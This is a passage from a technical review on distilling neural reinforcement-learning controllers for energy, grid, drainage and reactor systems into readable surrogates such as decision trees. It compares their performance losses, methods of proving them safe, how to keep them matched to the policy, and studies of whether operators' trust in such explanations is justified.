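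Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests over 14 days. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the neural policy's average reward than full trees of the same size. The paper shows the rewards only as box plots, which support this ranking but don't give an exact loss.

### A tree that kept 5% of the gain

A battery controller for an office building lost far more when distilled into a decision tree. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) used measurements from a building with solar panels on a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany. They trained neural policies with six methods on data from the summer of 2024 and tested them on the last fifth of the data, about 19 days. The best policy, trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), earned €568 more than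 the existing control. A tree fitted to this policy, with at most five levels of tests, earned €29 more than the existing control.

The tree therefore kept about 5% of the gain. Butt and colleagues conclude that their trees cannot replace the neural policies, but suggest this tree as an alternative to the existing control for an owner who wants a readable rule.

One likely cause of the loss is that the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing, while the neural policy could set any current between −60 and +60 amperes. Butt and colleagues also fitted a tree to the building's existing control, and this copy did €1,420 worse than the original. The fitting procedure evidently loses a lot of value even when it isn't imitating a neural policy, so the A2C policy's complexity may not be the main reason for the loss.

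Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues made this kind of check on purpose in an earlier conference paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (2023). They first fitted trees to the conventional rules of a simulated factory energy supply, then turned to neural policies. Trees with no depth limit raised the annual cost from 31,648 to about 32,000 units, roughly 1%, but a standard pruning method removed switching operations that the rules required. An engineer can run the same check before distilling a neural policy. If the copy of a known controller performs badly, the inputs, actions or tree size need changing first.

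The Karlsruhe tree showed that the neural policy discharges the battery when it is more than 90% full, and otherwise considers prices, among other inputs. It also listed humidity as important, but a tree cannot show whether a policy has good reason to use an input. When Butt and colleagues retrained the policy without humidity, its gain fell to €32.50, whereas without the solar measurement it fell only to €357. A battery controller has no obvious reason to need humidity more than solar output, so some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs.

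### A wind farm and the choice of reference

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, simulated a 370 MW Belgian offshore wind farm using the farm's own measurements and historical grid data. The farm sells a scheduled amount of power and pays or receives a price for any deviation in each 15-minute period. It can reduce this cost by cutting its output when the grid has too much power. This is difficult because the price becomes known only afterwards, and such a large farm can change the price by reacting to it.

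The main surrogate was an explainable boosting machine, the sum of readable curves and tables described earlier for the walking robot. Costs in the table are averages over six months of test data, in euros per installed megawatt per 15-minute period.

| Controller | $R^2$ with neural policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Price-threshold rule | – | 1.47 |
| Tree, two levels | 0.38 | 1.21 |
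| Tree, three levels | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Boosting machine, 15 terms | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Boosting machine, 7 terms chosen with experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Same 7 terms, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Neural policy | – | 0.21 |

The last surrogate gave more weight to states where the neural policy earned more than the price-threshold rule. This lowered the cost by 8% without changing $R^2$, so measuring only fidelity would miss the improvement. A black-box model with many trees reached an $R^2$ of only 0.72, so part of the neural policy's behaviour was hard to reproduce even without a limit on size.

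Reducing the model from 15 terms to seven made it easier to defend but less like the neural policy. The full model raised the farm's output when the farm had already produced more than scheduled. That is reasonable if the surplus is deliberate, but if it comes from a forecasting error, the increase pushes the farm further off schedule regardless of what the grid needs. The experts replaced this term, which is appropriate if the surrogate is meant to replace the neural policy but not if it is meant to explain it.

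The curves also showed that, unexpectedly, both the surrogate and the neural policy cut output more sharply at prices between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than at even lower prices. Bruninx and colleagues found in the data that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimated price fell in this band. They suggest that other companies' controllers start reacting only at lower prices and may then push the price back up.

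Bruninx and colleagues made a three-level soft tree readable by using only its most probable leaf, but this lowered $R^2$ from 0.56 to 0.27, below the 0.45 of an ordinary three-level tree.

### Grid surrogates that outlasted the neural policy

A grid operator can relieve an overloaded line through topology control, which means moving lines, generators or loads from one busbar to another within a substation to change where the power flows. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) studied this in Grid2Op, a grid simulator, on a small network with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions.

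The neural policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The data for the surrogates came only from states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit, with three of the policy's actions sampled in each state. A decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees, were then fitted to these data. The test covered 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each.

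| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with PPO's top action | Average reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| PPO neural policy | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree and the forest performed almost identically, although they agreed with the neural policy to very different degrees. Two actions dominated the data, one at substation 8 and one at substation 3, so deciding when to use them may have been most of the task.

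Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the surrogates did better partly because they always take the same action in the same state, while the neural policy sometimes samples a poor one. Always taking the neural policy's most probable action would test this. If its reward then rose to about 5,600, the surrogates' advantage would come from removing the randomness rather than from the tree. They also say the neural policy was not fully optimised after 200,000 training steps.

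The averages don't show some of the risks. In one episode, the tree finished all three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. In another, all four controllers failed at about the same time.

### Why the grid tree is a weak explanation

Dmitruka and Freivalds also compared which inputs the controllers used. They shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The neural policy depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially line 11. The tree and the forest depended most on which busbar each element was connected to.

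Busbar positions and line loads can predict the same action because they change together. Switching an element to another busbar also changes the line loads, so in the recorded data the busbar positions may track the loads well enough to predict the action. An operator who reads the tree would conclude that the neural policy responds to the busbar positions, when it mainly responds to the loads.

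The error matters when the operator asks what would happen under different conditions. Suppose demand falls and line 11 carries 30% less power, but the busbar positions stay the same. The neural policy might stop switching while the tree keeps switching. A tree can therefore predict most of a policy's actions in familiar conditions and still misrepresent the reasons for them.

This is less of a problem if the tree itself controls the grid, because its tests then determine its actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that it may still perform badly when familiar busbar positions occur with unfamiliar loads.

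In the shuffling test, shuffling one input may have little effect if another carries the same information, because the model can still use the other. A better test of the tree as an explanation would be to change the demand in the simulator, keep the busbar positions fixed, and let the simulator recalculate the line loads. If the tree and the neural policy responded differently, the operator should not use the tree to explain the policy.

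### Drains and pumps

Tian, Fu and colleagues, in *Improving the interpretability of deep reinforcement learning in urban drainage system operation*, used tree-based surrogates to study two neural policies for a real city's drainage system, a Q-network and a policy trained with PPO. Both were meant to reduce flooding and sewer overflows, and both did better than the rules in use. The comparison was presumably simulated, since three controllers cannot be tested on the same storm in a real city.

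The surrogates were used for explanation, and they suggested that the PPO policy was easier to understand and that the Q-network looked further ahead. A separate probability analysis identified three situations in which the neural policies could not help: when the storage was full, when the peak flow had already passed the gates or pumps, and when a lot of water reached one place at once. This list may be more useful to an operator than the trees, because it shows when the controller cannot help.

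A recent paper by Islam, Yao and colleagues, *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, also combines a neural policy with readable rules, but without distilling the policy. They trained a Q-network to switch five groups of pumps in a simulated town water supply. A separate program checks each action before it reaches the pumps. Its rules first correct tank levels outside the safe range, then respond to trends that would soon take a level out of range, and then account for demand. If no rule applies, the program passes the network's action to the pumps unchanged.

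Over one simulated week, the rules raised the share of time that tanks spent at safe levels from 76% to 85%. They also raised the average cost from 0.168 to 0.218 on a normalised scale. Islam and colleagues call this 30% increase modest. In one tank that the rules did not cover, the share of time at safe levels fell from 98% to 83%. The rules come from engineers' knowledge rather than from the network's actions, so they don't explain the network, and the change in cost is not a distillation loss.

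### A transparent surrogate for a reactor fault

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues studied a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. Water can still circulate because hot water rises and cooled water sinks, but the submarine's tilt changes the flow. Their simplified simulation has a loop with two legs, each with four heaters that stand in for the reactor's power. A neural policy trained with PPO switches the heaters to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit.

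The policy receives seven inputs: the tilt, and the current and two previous temperatures in each leg. The surrogate is an 11-level tree that uses only the two current temperatures. It matched up to 97% of the policy's actions, but Montana and colleagues say that leaving out the other inputs makes it unusable as a controller. The tree's data appear to come from a constant tilt, so the 97% match is weak evidence of how the policy responds when the submarine tilts, the disturbance the policy has to handle.

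The tree did help reveal a strange rule in the policy, which turns on all the heaters when one leg is much hotter than the other. Montana and colleagues consider this "arguably not a concern" because the simulated physics prevents such a large difference. However, a faulty sensor could still report one, and the policy would turn on all the heaters when it should be reducing the heat. A controller meant for emergencies should be tested with faulty sensors, and this tree shows which false readings to try.

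### The results side by side

The last column gives the results for the reference controller, the teacher and the surrogate, in that order, where all three are available. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The table leaves out the pump-scheduling study because it has no surrogate.

| Study | Tested on | Teacher | Surrogate | Fidelity | Reference / teacher / surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
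| An and colleagues | Simulated building, two cities | Search on a learned model | Trees, 1,199 and 3,291 nodes | – | Energy saved: 0 / – / 221 kWh (CLUE: 162) |
| Gokhale and colleagues | Simulated home battery | Q-network | Trees, 3 or 7 tests | – | Surrogate 20–25% better than rules |
| Van Puyvelde and colleagues | Simulated heat pump | Q-network | Trees, 3 to 31 tests | – | Box plots only |
| Butt and colleagues | Recorded building data | A2C policy | Tree, up to 5 levels | – | Gain: €0 / 568 / 29 |
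| Stobert and colleagues | Simulated factory energy supply | Conventional rules | Trees, unlimited depth | – | Cost: – / 31,648 / about 32,000 |
| Bruninx and colleagues | Simulated wind farm with real data | Soft actor-critic policy | Boosting machine, 7 terms, weighted | $R^2$ 0.57 | Cost: €3.22 / 0.21 / 0.58 |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Simulated grid | PPO policy | Tree, 199 nodes | 78.3% | Reward: 1,821 / 4,530 / 5,584 |
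| Tian and colleagues | City drains, presumably simulated | Q-network and PPO policy | Tree-based models | – | Both neural policies beat the rules |
| Montana and colleagues | Simulated reactor cooling loop | PPO policy | Tree, 11 levels, 2 inputs | Up to 97% | Surrogate not usable as a controller |

### Why the losses cannot be averaged

The size of a reported loss can depend considerably on the controller used as the baseline for savings. The wind farm's seven-term weighted surrogate kept 88% of the neural policy's saving when measured against no control, but only 71% when measured against the price-threshold rule. Its remaining cost was 2.8 times the neural policy's. All three figures are correct, so an average across studies would depend on which one each paper reported.

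Averaging percentages can mislead even within one study. An and colleagues report that their trees saved 68.4% more energy than CLUE. This is the average of about 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson, where CLUE saved very little. Across both cities combined, the trees saved 37% more than CLUE.

The reported loss also depends on the quality of the teacher. The grid tree achieved 139% of its teacher's improvement, but longer training might have produced a teacher that the tree could not beat. In the Karlsruhe study, the tree compares poorly with the A2C policy, which gained €568, but it would have compared very well with another neural policy that did €132 worse than the existing control.

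The simulators also differ, and most of the tests were short, covering one January, two weeks, or 19 summer days. Researchers usually tested the surrogate in the same simulator they had used to train the neural policy, so any errors in the simulator affected both. As the pendulum formulas showed, a surrogate can lose much more performance than the neural policy when the simulator changes.

Published studies are probably not typical of all attempts, because researchers have less reason to publish a new method if its surrogate performs badly. In this table, the studies that offer a surrogate as a working controller report gains or moderate losses. Only Butt and colleagues and Montana and colleagues say their trees cannot replace the neural policy, and both groups used the trees mainly as explanations, so poor control did not undermine their papers. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but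 if failed replacement surrogates often go unpublished, the average published loss will be lower than the average across all attempts.

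## Deciding which controller runs the plant

Once an engineer has fitted and tested a surrogate, someone has to decide whether it will run the plant or only explain the neural policy that does. The reported losses don't settle the question. The Karlsruhe battery tree gave up nearly all of its teacher's gain, while the power-grid tree did better than its teacher. The decision also depends on what an engineer can prove about each controller. (The tank and wind-farm calculations in this section are the author's own.)

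### The case for a replacement

The rules in a replacement surrogate control the plant directly, so an engineer who corrects a dangerous branch makes the plant safer. With an explanatory surrogate, the neural policy still runs the plant. Correcting the same branch there doesn't change how the plant behaves, and may hide a fault that the neural policy still has.

Small controllers are also easier to analyse. Cyranka and colleagues calculated guaranteed limits on the penalties of bad runs when a formula controlled the cart-pole. They couldn't do this for the neural policy, because its layers of 400 and 300 neurons made the intervals too wide to be useful.

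Sometimes the surrogate is also more stable. *SINDy-RL* (2024) describes a swing-up task in which a neural network started to do worse in the full simulator and became unstable near the balance point. A polynomial fitted to that network stayed stable, and its median return was about 20% better. Both did much worse than an earlier network and its surrogate, so going back to one of those would have been sensible.

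### The case for keeping the neural policy

The neural policy may be worth much more than its surrogate. For the Belgian wind farm, the better of the two seven-term surrogates cost €0.37 more per installed megawatt than the neural policy in each 15-minute period. Over 370 MW, that is about €4.8 million a year, if the six test months were typical. A wrong action there mostly costs money, so the owner might reasonably let the neural policy run the farm and show the surrogate to the staff.

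A neural policy may also cope better with disturbances. Cyranka and colleagues scored their cart-pole controllers with a penalty that included the speeds of the cart and the pole, which exposes faults like the runaway cart. The formula's average penalty was 2,257 and the neural policy's was 426. Under a different numerical scheme, the formula's rose to 3,123 and the neural policy's fell to 336. A tree with constant leaves has the further drawback of chattering.

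Engineers can still prove some properties of the controller if they keep the neural policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks of a single decision from checks of a whole run. A single-decision check might test whether the valve is at least 70% open whenever the level is 15 to 25 cm too high. Several tools can run such checks on trained networks, although the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Checks of whole runs are much harder because they must also cover the build-up of small errors.

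When a neural policy runs the plant, the tree that explains it can cover only the current conditions instead of all of them. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) builds trees that show the actions a policy is likely to take over the next few steps and their estimated results. These trees may be more useful than a general rule to an operator who wants to know what the controller is about to do, but they require a simulator that can track the plant's current state.

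### What VIPER's experiments proved about trees

A proof covers every state in a stated range, while a test run covers only one starting state. Decision trees suit proofs because each leaf applies a simple rule within a region that has straight edges.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a toy version of Pong in which the opponent was a wall and the tree only had to keep returning the ball. They described the movements of the ball and paddle as linear conditions, then used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such conditions, to search for a losing run. They only had to consider a ball falling from the upper half of the screen. If the paddle always returns such a ball within 40 steps, the same argument applies to the next fall, so the proof covers a game of any length.

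The tree had played perfectly in its test games, but the solver found a losing run. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen a poor one. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also removed the fault. Each check took less than five seconds.

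This doesn't make the network safer than the tree. Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether the network had other losing runs. They knew about the tree's fault because they could search the tree completely, and they could repair the fault because they could read the branch that caused it.

The cart-pole results were weaker. With a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that a tree would keep the pole up for the first ten steps. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole comes to rest upright, but neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable. Both still earned the maximum return because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers obtained the stability proof mentioned earlier only when they distilled a conventional optimal controller instead. A proof cannot make a controller stable,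 so if a plant must settle at its setpoint, the engineer has to build that requirement into the teacher or the fitting.

### Longer proofs

Ten steps turned out to be too few to show that a tree is safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and checked them over up to 200 steps. Their software starts with a box containing all the permitted starting states. The tree's tests divide the box into pieces with one action each, and for each piece the software calculates a new box that encloses every state the system could reach one step later. It repeats this until a box extends outside the safe region or the steps run out. The boxes are slightly too large, so a successful check proves that the tree is safe for the steps checked, but a failed one may be a false alarm.

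König and colleagues checked three VIPER trees and three tree policies trained directly, all with nearly the maximum return. All six passed the check over ten steps, but none passed over 200. For two of the VIPER trees, they confirmed the fault by finding actual runs that broke the limits. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure. A plant that used this tree and started from a new random state every minute would fail about once every 16 years.

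König and colleagues then retrained tree policies from the regions that had led to failures. On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of proven steps from 64 to at least 93, but the mean return fell from 496 to 423, and the software usually ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps. On the mountain car, 53 of 60 retraining runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal from every permitted start, compared with 46 when retraining did not use the failure regions. This kind of retraining, like tuning a formula's constants for return, suits a surrogate meant to replace the original policy better than one meant to explain it.

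### A transfer bound for the tank

The engineer can use these proofs to draw conclusions about the neural policy only if they also know how much the plant's state can differ under the two controllers. This difference is easy to work out for the tank and four-leaf tree used to illustrate fidelity.

Suppose that two identical tanks start at the same level and receive the same inflow $d$. The neural policy controls one, with level error $e_\pi$, and the tree controls the other, with level error $e_f$. As long as the valve is not at its limits, the neural policy's opening is $0.5 + 2e$. The tree's opening is $0.5 + 2e + \delta$, where $\delta$ is never more than 0.125 in either direction. After one step,

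$$e_\pi' = 0.8\,e_\pi + 0.1\,(d - 0.5)$$

$$e_f' = 0.8\,e_f + 0.1\,(d - 0.5) - 0.1\,\delta$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap between the levels, $g = e_f - e_\pi$:

$$g' = 0.8\,g - 0.1\,\delta$$

At each step, feedback removes a fifth of the existing gap, and the disagreement adds at most $0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.0125$ m. The gap therefore can't exceed

$$0.0125\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.125}{0.2} = 0.0625 \text{ m}$$

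The tank levels under the tree and the neural policy stay within 6.25 cm of each other, however long the tanks run. The gap comes close to this limit at an inflow of 0.63, where the tree's level reaches about 12.5 cm and the neural policy's settles at 6.5 cm. If an engineer proves that the tree keeps the level error below 20 cm, it follows that the neural policy keeps it below 26.25 cm under the same conditions.

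The calculation holds only if both levels stay within 25 cm of the setpoint, where the neural policy's valve is not at a limit. Starting within 18.75 cm of the setpoint and keeping the inflow between 0.125 and 0.875 ensures this. At an inflow of 0.9, the tank overflows under the tree but not under the neural policy, even though their openings never differ by more than 0.125. More than 25 cm above the setpoint, the neural policy's valve is fully open and can't respond to a further rise, so the factor of 0.8 no longer applies.

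### Why such a bound is hard to obtain

The bound requires the largest difference between the two controllers over the whole operating range. An average error is not enough, and neither is the largest difference in a log, because the true maximum may be larger.

One way to find the largest difference between the controllers is to compare them at closely spaced states and limit how much the neural policy can change in between. In the tank, the neural policy's opening changes by 2 for each metre of level, so about 50 checkpoints, 1 cm apart, give the largest difference to within 0.01. With six measurements and 100 values of each, this method would need a trillion checkpoints.

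A real network's steepest slope, its Lipschitz constant, is also hard to determine. *Cocktail* (2021) multiplies the constants of the layers, which can greatly overstate it. Five layers with a constant of 5 each give 3,125. If that were the only known limit on the slope of the tank's policy, the checkpoints would have to be less than a hundredth of a millimetre apart. *Cocktail* reports that students trained to have a smaller constant take much less computation to verify.

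When actions are on-off, the largest difference between the two controllers' actions is 1 if they switch at even slightly different points, so a bound based on that difference is rarely useful.

The engineer must also show that feedback shrinks the gap. In the tank example, the factor of 0.8 came from the neural policy's known slope. The engineer could not have calculated it from a tree with constant leaves, but could from a smooth surrogate such as $u = 0.5 + 2e$, whose slope can be read from the formula. If the gap grows by 5% a step instead of shrinking by 20%, it could reach 33 m after 100 steps with the same differences in valve opening.

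Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, used software to compute the largest possible difference between the outputs of a neural-network cruise controller and its surrogate, given the same inputs from a stated range. The difference was 1.02 in the units of the acceleration command. Their surrogate was a smaller network, not a readable rule. They widened its output by a margin based on this figure and calculated how close the cars could get during three seconds of emergency braking. This calculation took 1.1 seconds, compared with 12.4 for the original network.

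However, their printed formula widens the output by only half the largest difference in each direction. If the two networks always differed by this largest difference, the original network's action would lie outside the margin. An engineer using the method should widen the output by the full difference.

When a controller works from camera images, even this calculation is impractical. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) instead estimated the difference statistically. It divided the starting states into regions, sampled 60 runs in each, and chose a limit for each region that a new random run from there should stay within with at least 95% probability. The surrogates were small networks that used measurements such as position and speed rather than images.

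For a pendulum, Geng and colleagues used limits on the difference between the two controllers' actions to verify only 6% of the regions that simulations had shown to be safe. Four surrogates, each for its own part of the range, raised this to 41%. Limits on the distance between the controllers' trajectories worked better, verifying 47% with one surrogate and 79% with four. Several local surrogates are therefore worth considering when one is too inaccurate. But as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a statistical limit is weaker than a proof. It allows exceptions and applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as the sample.

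An exact copy would remove the difference between the surrogate and the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents a procedure for turning a neural controller into an equivalent tree, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. The tree can still be hard to read, because it has to reproduce every linear law that the network uses. A network with four inputs and one layer of 20 ReLU neurons, each either off or linear, can apply up to 6,196 different linear laws by the author's calculation.

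### Letting a proven rule overrule the neural policy

The neural policy can also keep running the plant, and a simple, proven program can step in when necessary. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), software searches for a program that acts roughly like the neural policy and proves that the program keeps the system within a set of safe states. Under this arrangement, called a shield, the neural policy may choose any action that keeps the system inside this set, and the program takes over otherwise.

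For the tank, the shield could open the valve fully whenever the level is more than 20 cm too high. Suppose the inflow never exceeds the largest possible outflow. When the level is at most 20 cm too high, the neural policy can raise it by at most 10 cm in one step, by closing the valve. Above that, the valve is fully open and the level can't rise. So if the level starts less than 30 cm too high, it never gets more than 30 cm too high, whatever the network does. In steady operation, the shield would overrule the neural policy only at inflows above 0.9.

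This proof does not require a limit on how much two controllers differ. But it does not explain the neural policy's ordinary decisions, so the staff may still want an explanatory surrogate. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states and actions. The shield must also stay in place for as long as the neural policy runs the plant.

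### Making the choice

A reasonable starting point is to replace the policy with the surrogate if the surrogate stays within the process limits in every test and loses acceptably little return. The plant then runs on a rule that people can read, correct and, in simple cases, prove safe. The four-leaf tree fails this standard because it chatters and lets the tank overflow. The linear law $u = 0.5 + 2e$, limited to the valve's range, meets the standard and loses no return.

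If the surrogate performs much worse than the neural policy, or is too large to read or verify, there is little reason to use it to run the plant. The neural policy can keep running the plant, but its safety must then depend on tests of the policy itself, limits on its actions, interlocks and possibly a shield.

### Keeping the two controllers matched

The author suggests storing the neural policy and its surrogate under one version number, together with the training data, the simulator version, the test results and the assumptions behind any proof. The operators' display can then compare the surrogate's version number with that of the running policy and hide the surrogate if the numbers differ.

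An engineer should refit the surrogate after every retraining, even if the plant seems to behave as before. Suppose retraining doubles the tank policy's slope, from $0.5 + 2e$ to $0.5 + 4e$. At an inflow of 0.6, the error now settles at 2.5 cm instead of 5 cm. In both cases, the neural policy opens the valve to 0.60 and the old tree gives 0.625, so they disagree by the same amount. The disagreement grows only during a disturbance. At an error of 10 cm, the new policy opens the valve to 0.90, while the old tree still gives 0.625.

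Changes to the plant also call for new tests and usually a refit. For example, a larger feed pump that raises the highest inflow from 0.85 to 0.9 leaves both controllers unchanged, but it invalidates the transfer bound, and the tank overflows when the tree controls it. The engineer should also rerun any proofs, which took seconds for toy Pong but may be impractical for a larger tree or a longer run.

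Between refits, software can feed every live reading to both controllers and record the reading, the two actions and their difference. Readings taken during disturbances need a separate summary, because hours of steady operation would otherwise hide them.

The disagreement limit for withdrawing an explanatory surrogate should be set from a trial period with a correctly matched surrogate and policy. A limit of 0.07, the four-leaf tree's root-mean-square error over evenly spread levels, would remove the tree from the display on the first day, because the tree differs from the neural policy by about 0.125 near the setpoint. A limit of 0.15 would allow the tree's normal errors and would detect the doubled slope once a disturbance pushed the level about 7 cm too high.

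After a withdrawal, the surrogate should stay hidden until an engineer has found the cause, so that it doesn't keep disappearing and returning. Plant staff also need to decide in advance whether to keep running the neural policy in the meantime. Operators should switch to conventional control if they rely on the surrogate to supervise the policy, but they can keep the policy running if they have other ways to supervise it.

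When a surrogate has replaced the neural policy, disagreement between the two is a reason to investigate but not necessarily to switch controllers, because the surrogate's action may be better. The limits for taking the surrogate out of service should apply to process variables, such as the tank's level and the valve's daily travel.

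## Whether operators trust the surrogate, and whether they should

At Yokkaichi, operators who could not see why a valve was moving called a colleague. With an explanatory surrogate on the screen they could have read a rule instead, and would probably have felt better about leaving the controller on. That feeling is easy to measure with a questionnaire. Whether it is justified is harder to find out, and most of the experiments with people have not tried. (The tank calculations and the invented test scores in this section are the author's own.)

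### Four things to measure

Researchers use the word "trust" for several different things. Four measures matter in a control room.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask people to rate the controller | An operator gives it 4 out of 5 |
| Reliance | Record what people do | The operator leaves the valve in automatic during a surge |
| Prediction | Ask what the controller will do next, then compare | The operator expects an opening of 70%, and the valve moves to 70% |
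| Error detection | Include wrong actions and record who notices | The operator takes over when the valve closes on a nearly full tank |

Heavy reliance on a controller is appropriate if the controller is sound but dangerous otherwise, so measuring how much operators say they trust it, or how much they rely on it, isn't enough to tell whether that trust is deserved. Researchers can assess this by testing whether operators can predict the controller's actions and detect its errors, because those tasks have right answers.

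An operator may also be able to predict the controller's actions but not detect its errors, or the reverse. For example, an operator may know that the controller always closes the valve when the pressure drops and not realise that this is a mistake. Another may see an overflow coming but not know how the controller will respond.

### How a good-looking surrogate can make supervision worse

Suppose the tank's neural policy follows $u = 0.5 + 2e$ except when the inflow is above 0.9. During these surges, which hardly occurred in training, it holds the valve at 50%. If surges make up 1% of the readings, the surrogate $u = 0.5 + 2e$ has a fidelity of at least 99%.

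An operator who reads this surrogate learns the sensible rule that the valve opens wider as the tank fills. The rule is a good reason to rate the controller highly and leave it in automatic, and it lets the operator correctly predict the valve position in about 99 of 100 randomly chosen readings. But in a surge, the operator expects the valve to open and may turn to another screen, while the valve actually stays at 50%. At an inflow of 0.95, the level then rises by 4.5 cm a step and is more than 30 cm too high after seven steps. A colleague who never saw the surrogate, but remembers the valve staying at 50% in an earlier surge, might have kept watching.

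Operators' stated trust and reliance go up, but they get worse at predicting behavior and detecting errors in the states where the surrogate and the neural policy differ. Because those states are rare, operators' average prediction score may still improve.

An alert operator could avoid this harm if the screen displays the surrogate's valve opening next to the real one. In a surge, the two openings differ by 20 percentage points by the time the level is 10 cm too high, and the operator could notice that gap. An operator who has the surrogate only in a printed manual would not see it.

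### High fidelity and misplaced trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a surrogate could persuade people to accept a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. The model was a bail classifier that labeled defendants as risky or not risky to release before trial.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a classifier should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Because the classifier was a set of if-then rules, they could show it to some of the students and ask what they thought of it. They also fitted three surrogates to the classifier, each a set of if-then rules.

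Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw one randomly chosen version and answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
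| Surrogate 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same classifier, but those shown the surrogate with the highest fidelity trusted the classifier least, because that surrogate revealed the race and gender rules. The instructions had warned every student that the rules described correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect. With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but a gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is unlikely to be chance.

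Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that perfect fidelity would not rule this out. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ always be equal. A classifier that answers yes when $x_2 \ge 0$ and a surrogate that answers yes when $x_1 \ge 0$ then agree every time, although they use different inputs. In the tank, a level gauge and a pressure sensor at the bottom carry nearly the same information. If the neural policy uses the pressure sensor and the surrogate uses the gauge, operators who know that the pressure sensor drifts will be reassured by a rule that never mentions it. (The tree for the power grid had a similar mismatch.)

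The inputs don't have to match perfectly. A misleading surrogate is available whenever

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best readable surrogate $E$ disagrees with the model $B$. The term $\epsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best model that avoids the inputs people object to, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement that comes from explaining this second model without those inputs. The most disagreement that people will tolerate is $\epsilon_+$. If the terms on the left are 1%, twice 0.5%, and 0.5%, they add up to 2.5%. People who accept any surrogate with 97% fidelity tolerate 3% disagreement, so they could be misled. The theorem assumes that people judge a surrogate only by its inputs and its fidelity. The experiment supports the assumption about inputs, but it could not test the one about fidelity because all three surrogates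 had almost the same fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but an engineer could mislead operators by accident. The engineer might fit five trees of similar fidelity, ask the operators which one makes the most sense, and display that one. This selects the tree that best matches what operators already believe. The experts on the Belgian wind farm made a comparable choice when they replaced a term they found hard to defend.

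When another six students could question the classifier, for instance by asking for its rules for defendants of different races, only one would have deployed it. This small result suggests that operators might also be better served by a tool that answers questions such as "what does the controller do when this sensor reads high?" than by a single fixed tree.

The experiment's conditions were very different from those in a control room. The students gave one answer about a system they had never used, and nobody measured whether they could predict its decisions or catch its mistakes. Operators work with a controller for months and see what it does, which should correct some false impressions, though not about situations that come up once a year.

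### Saying one thing and doing another

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured reliance as well as stated trust. They recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave usable answers. Each participant played a social media administrator and marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then saw the same tweets again with a classifier's label and could change their answers.

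The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the version. It came with either no explanation or four highlighted words per tweet. High-fidelity explanations highlighted the words that had determined the classification, and those four words alone produced the same classification in at least 97% of cases. Low-fidelity explanations highlighted random words.

The table gives the average score on a 19-question trust questionnaire and how often people changed their answer to match the classifier's when they had the chance.

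| Classifier | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer |
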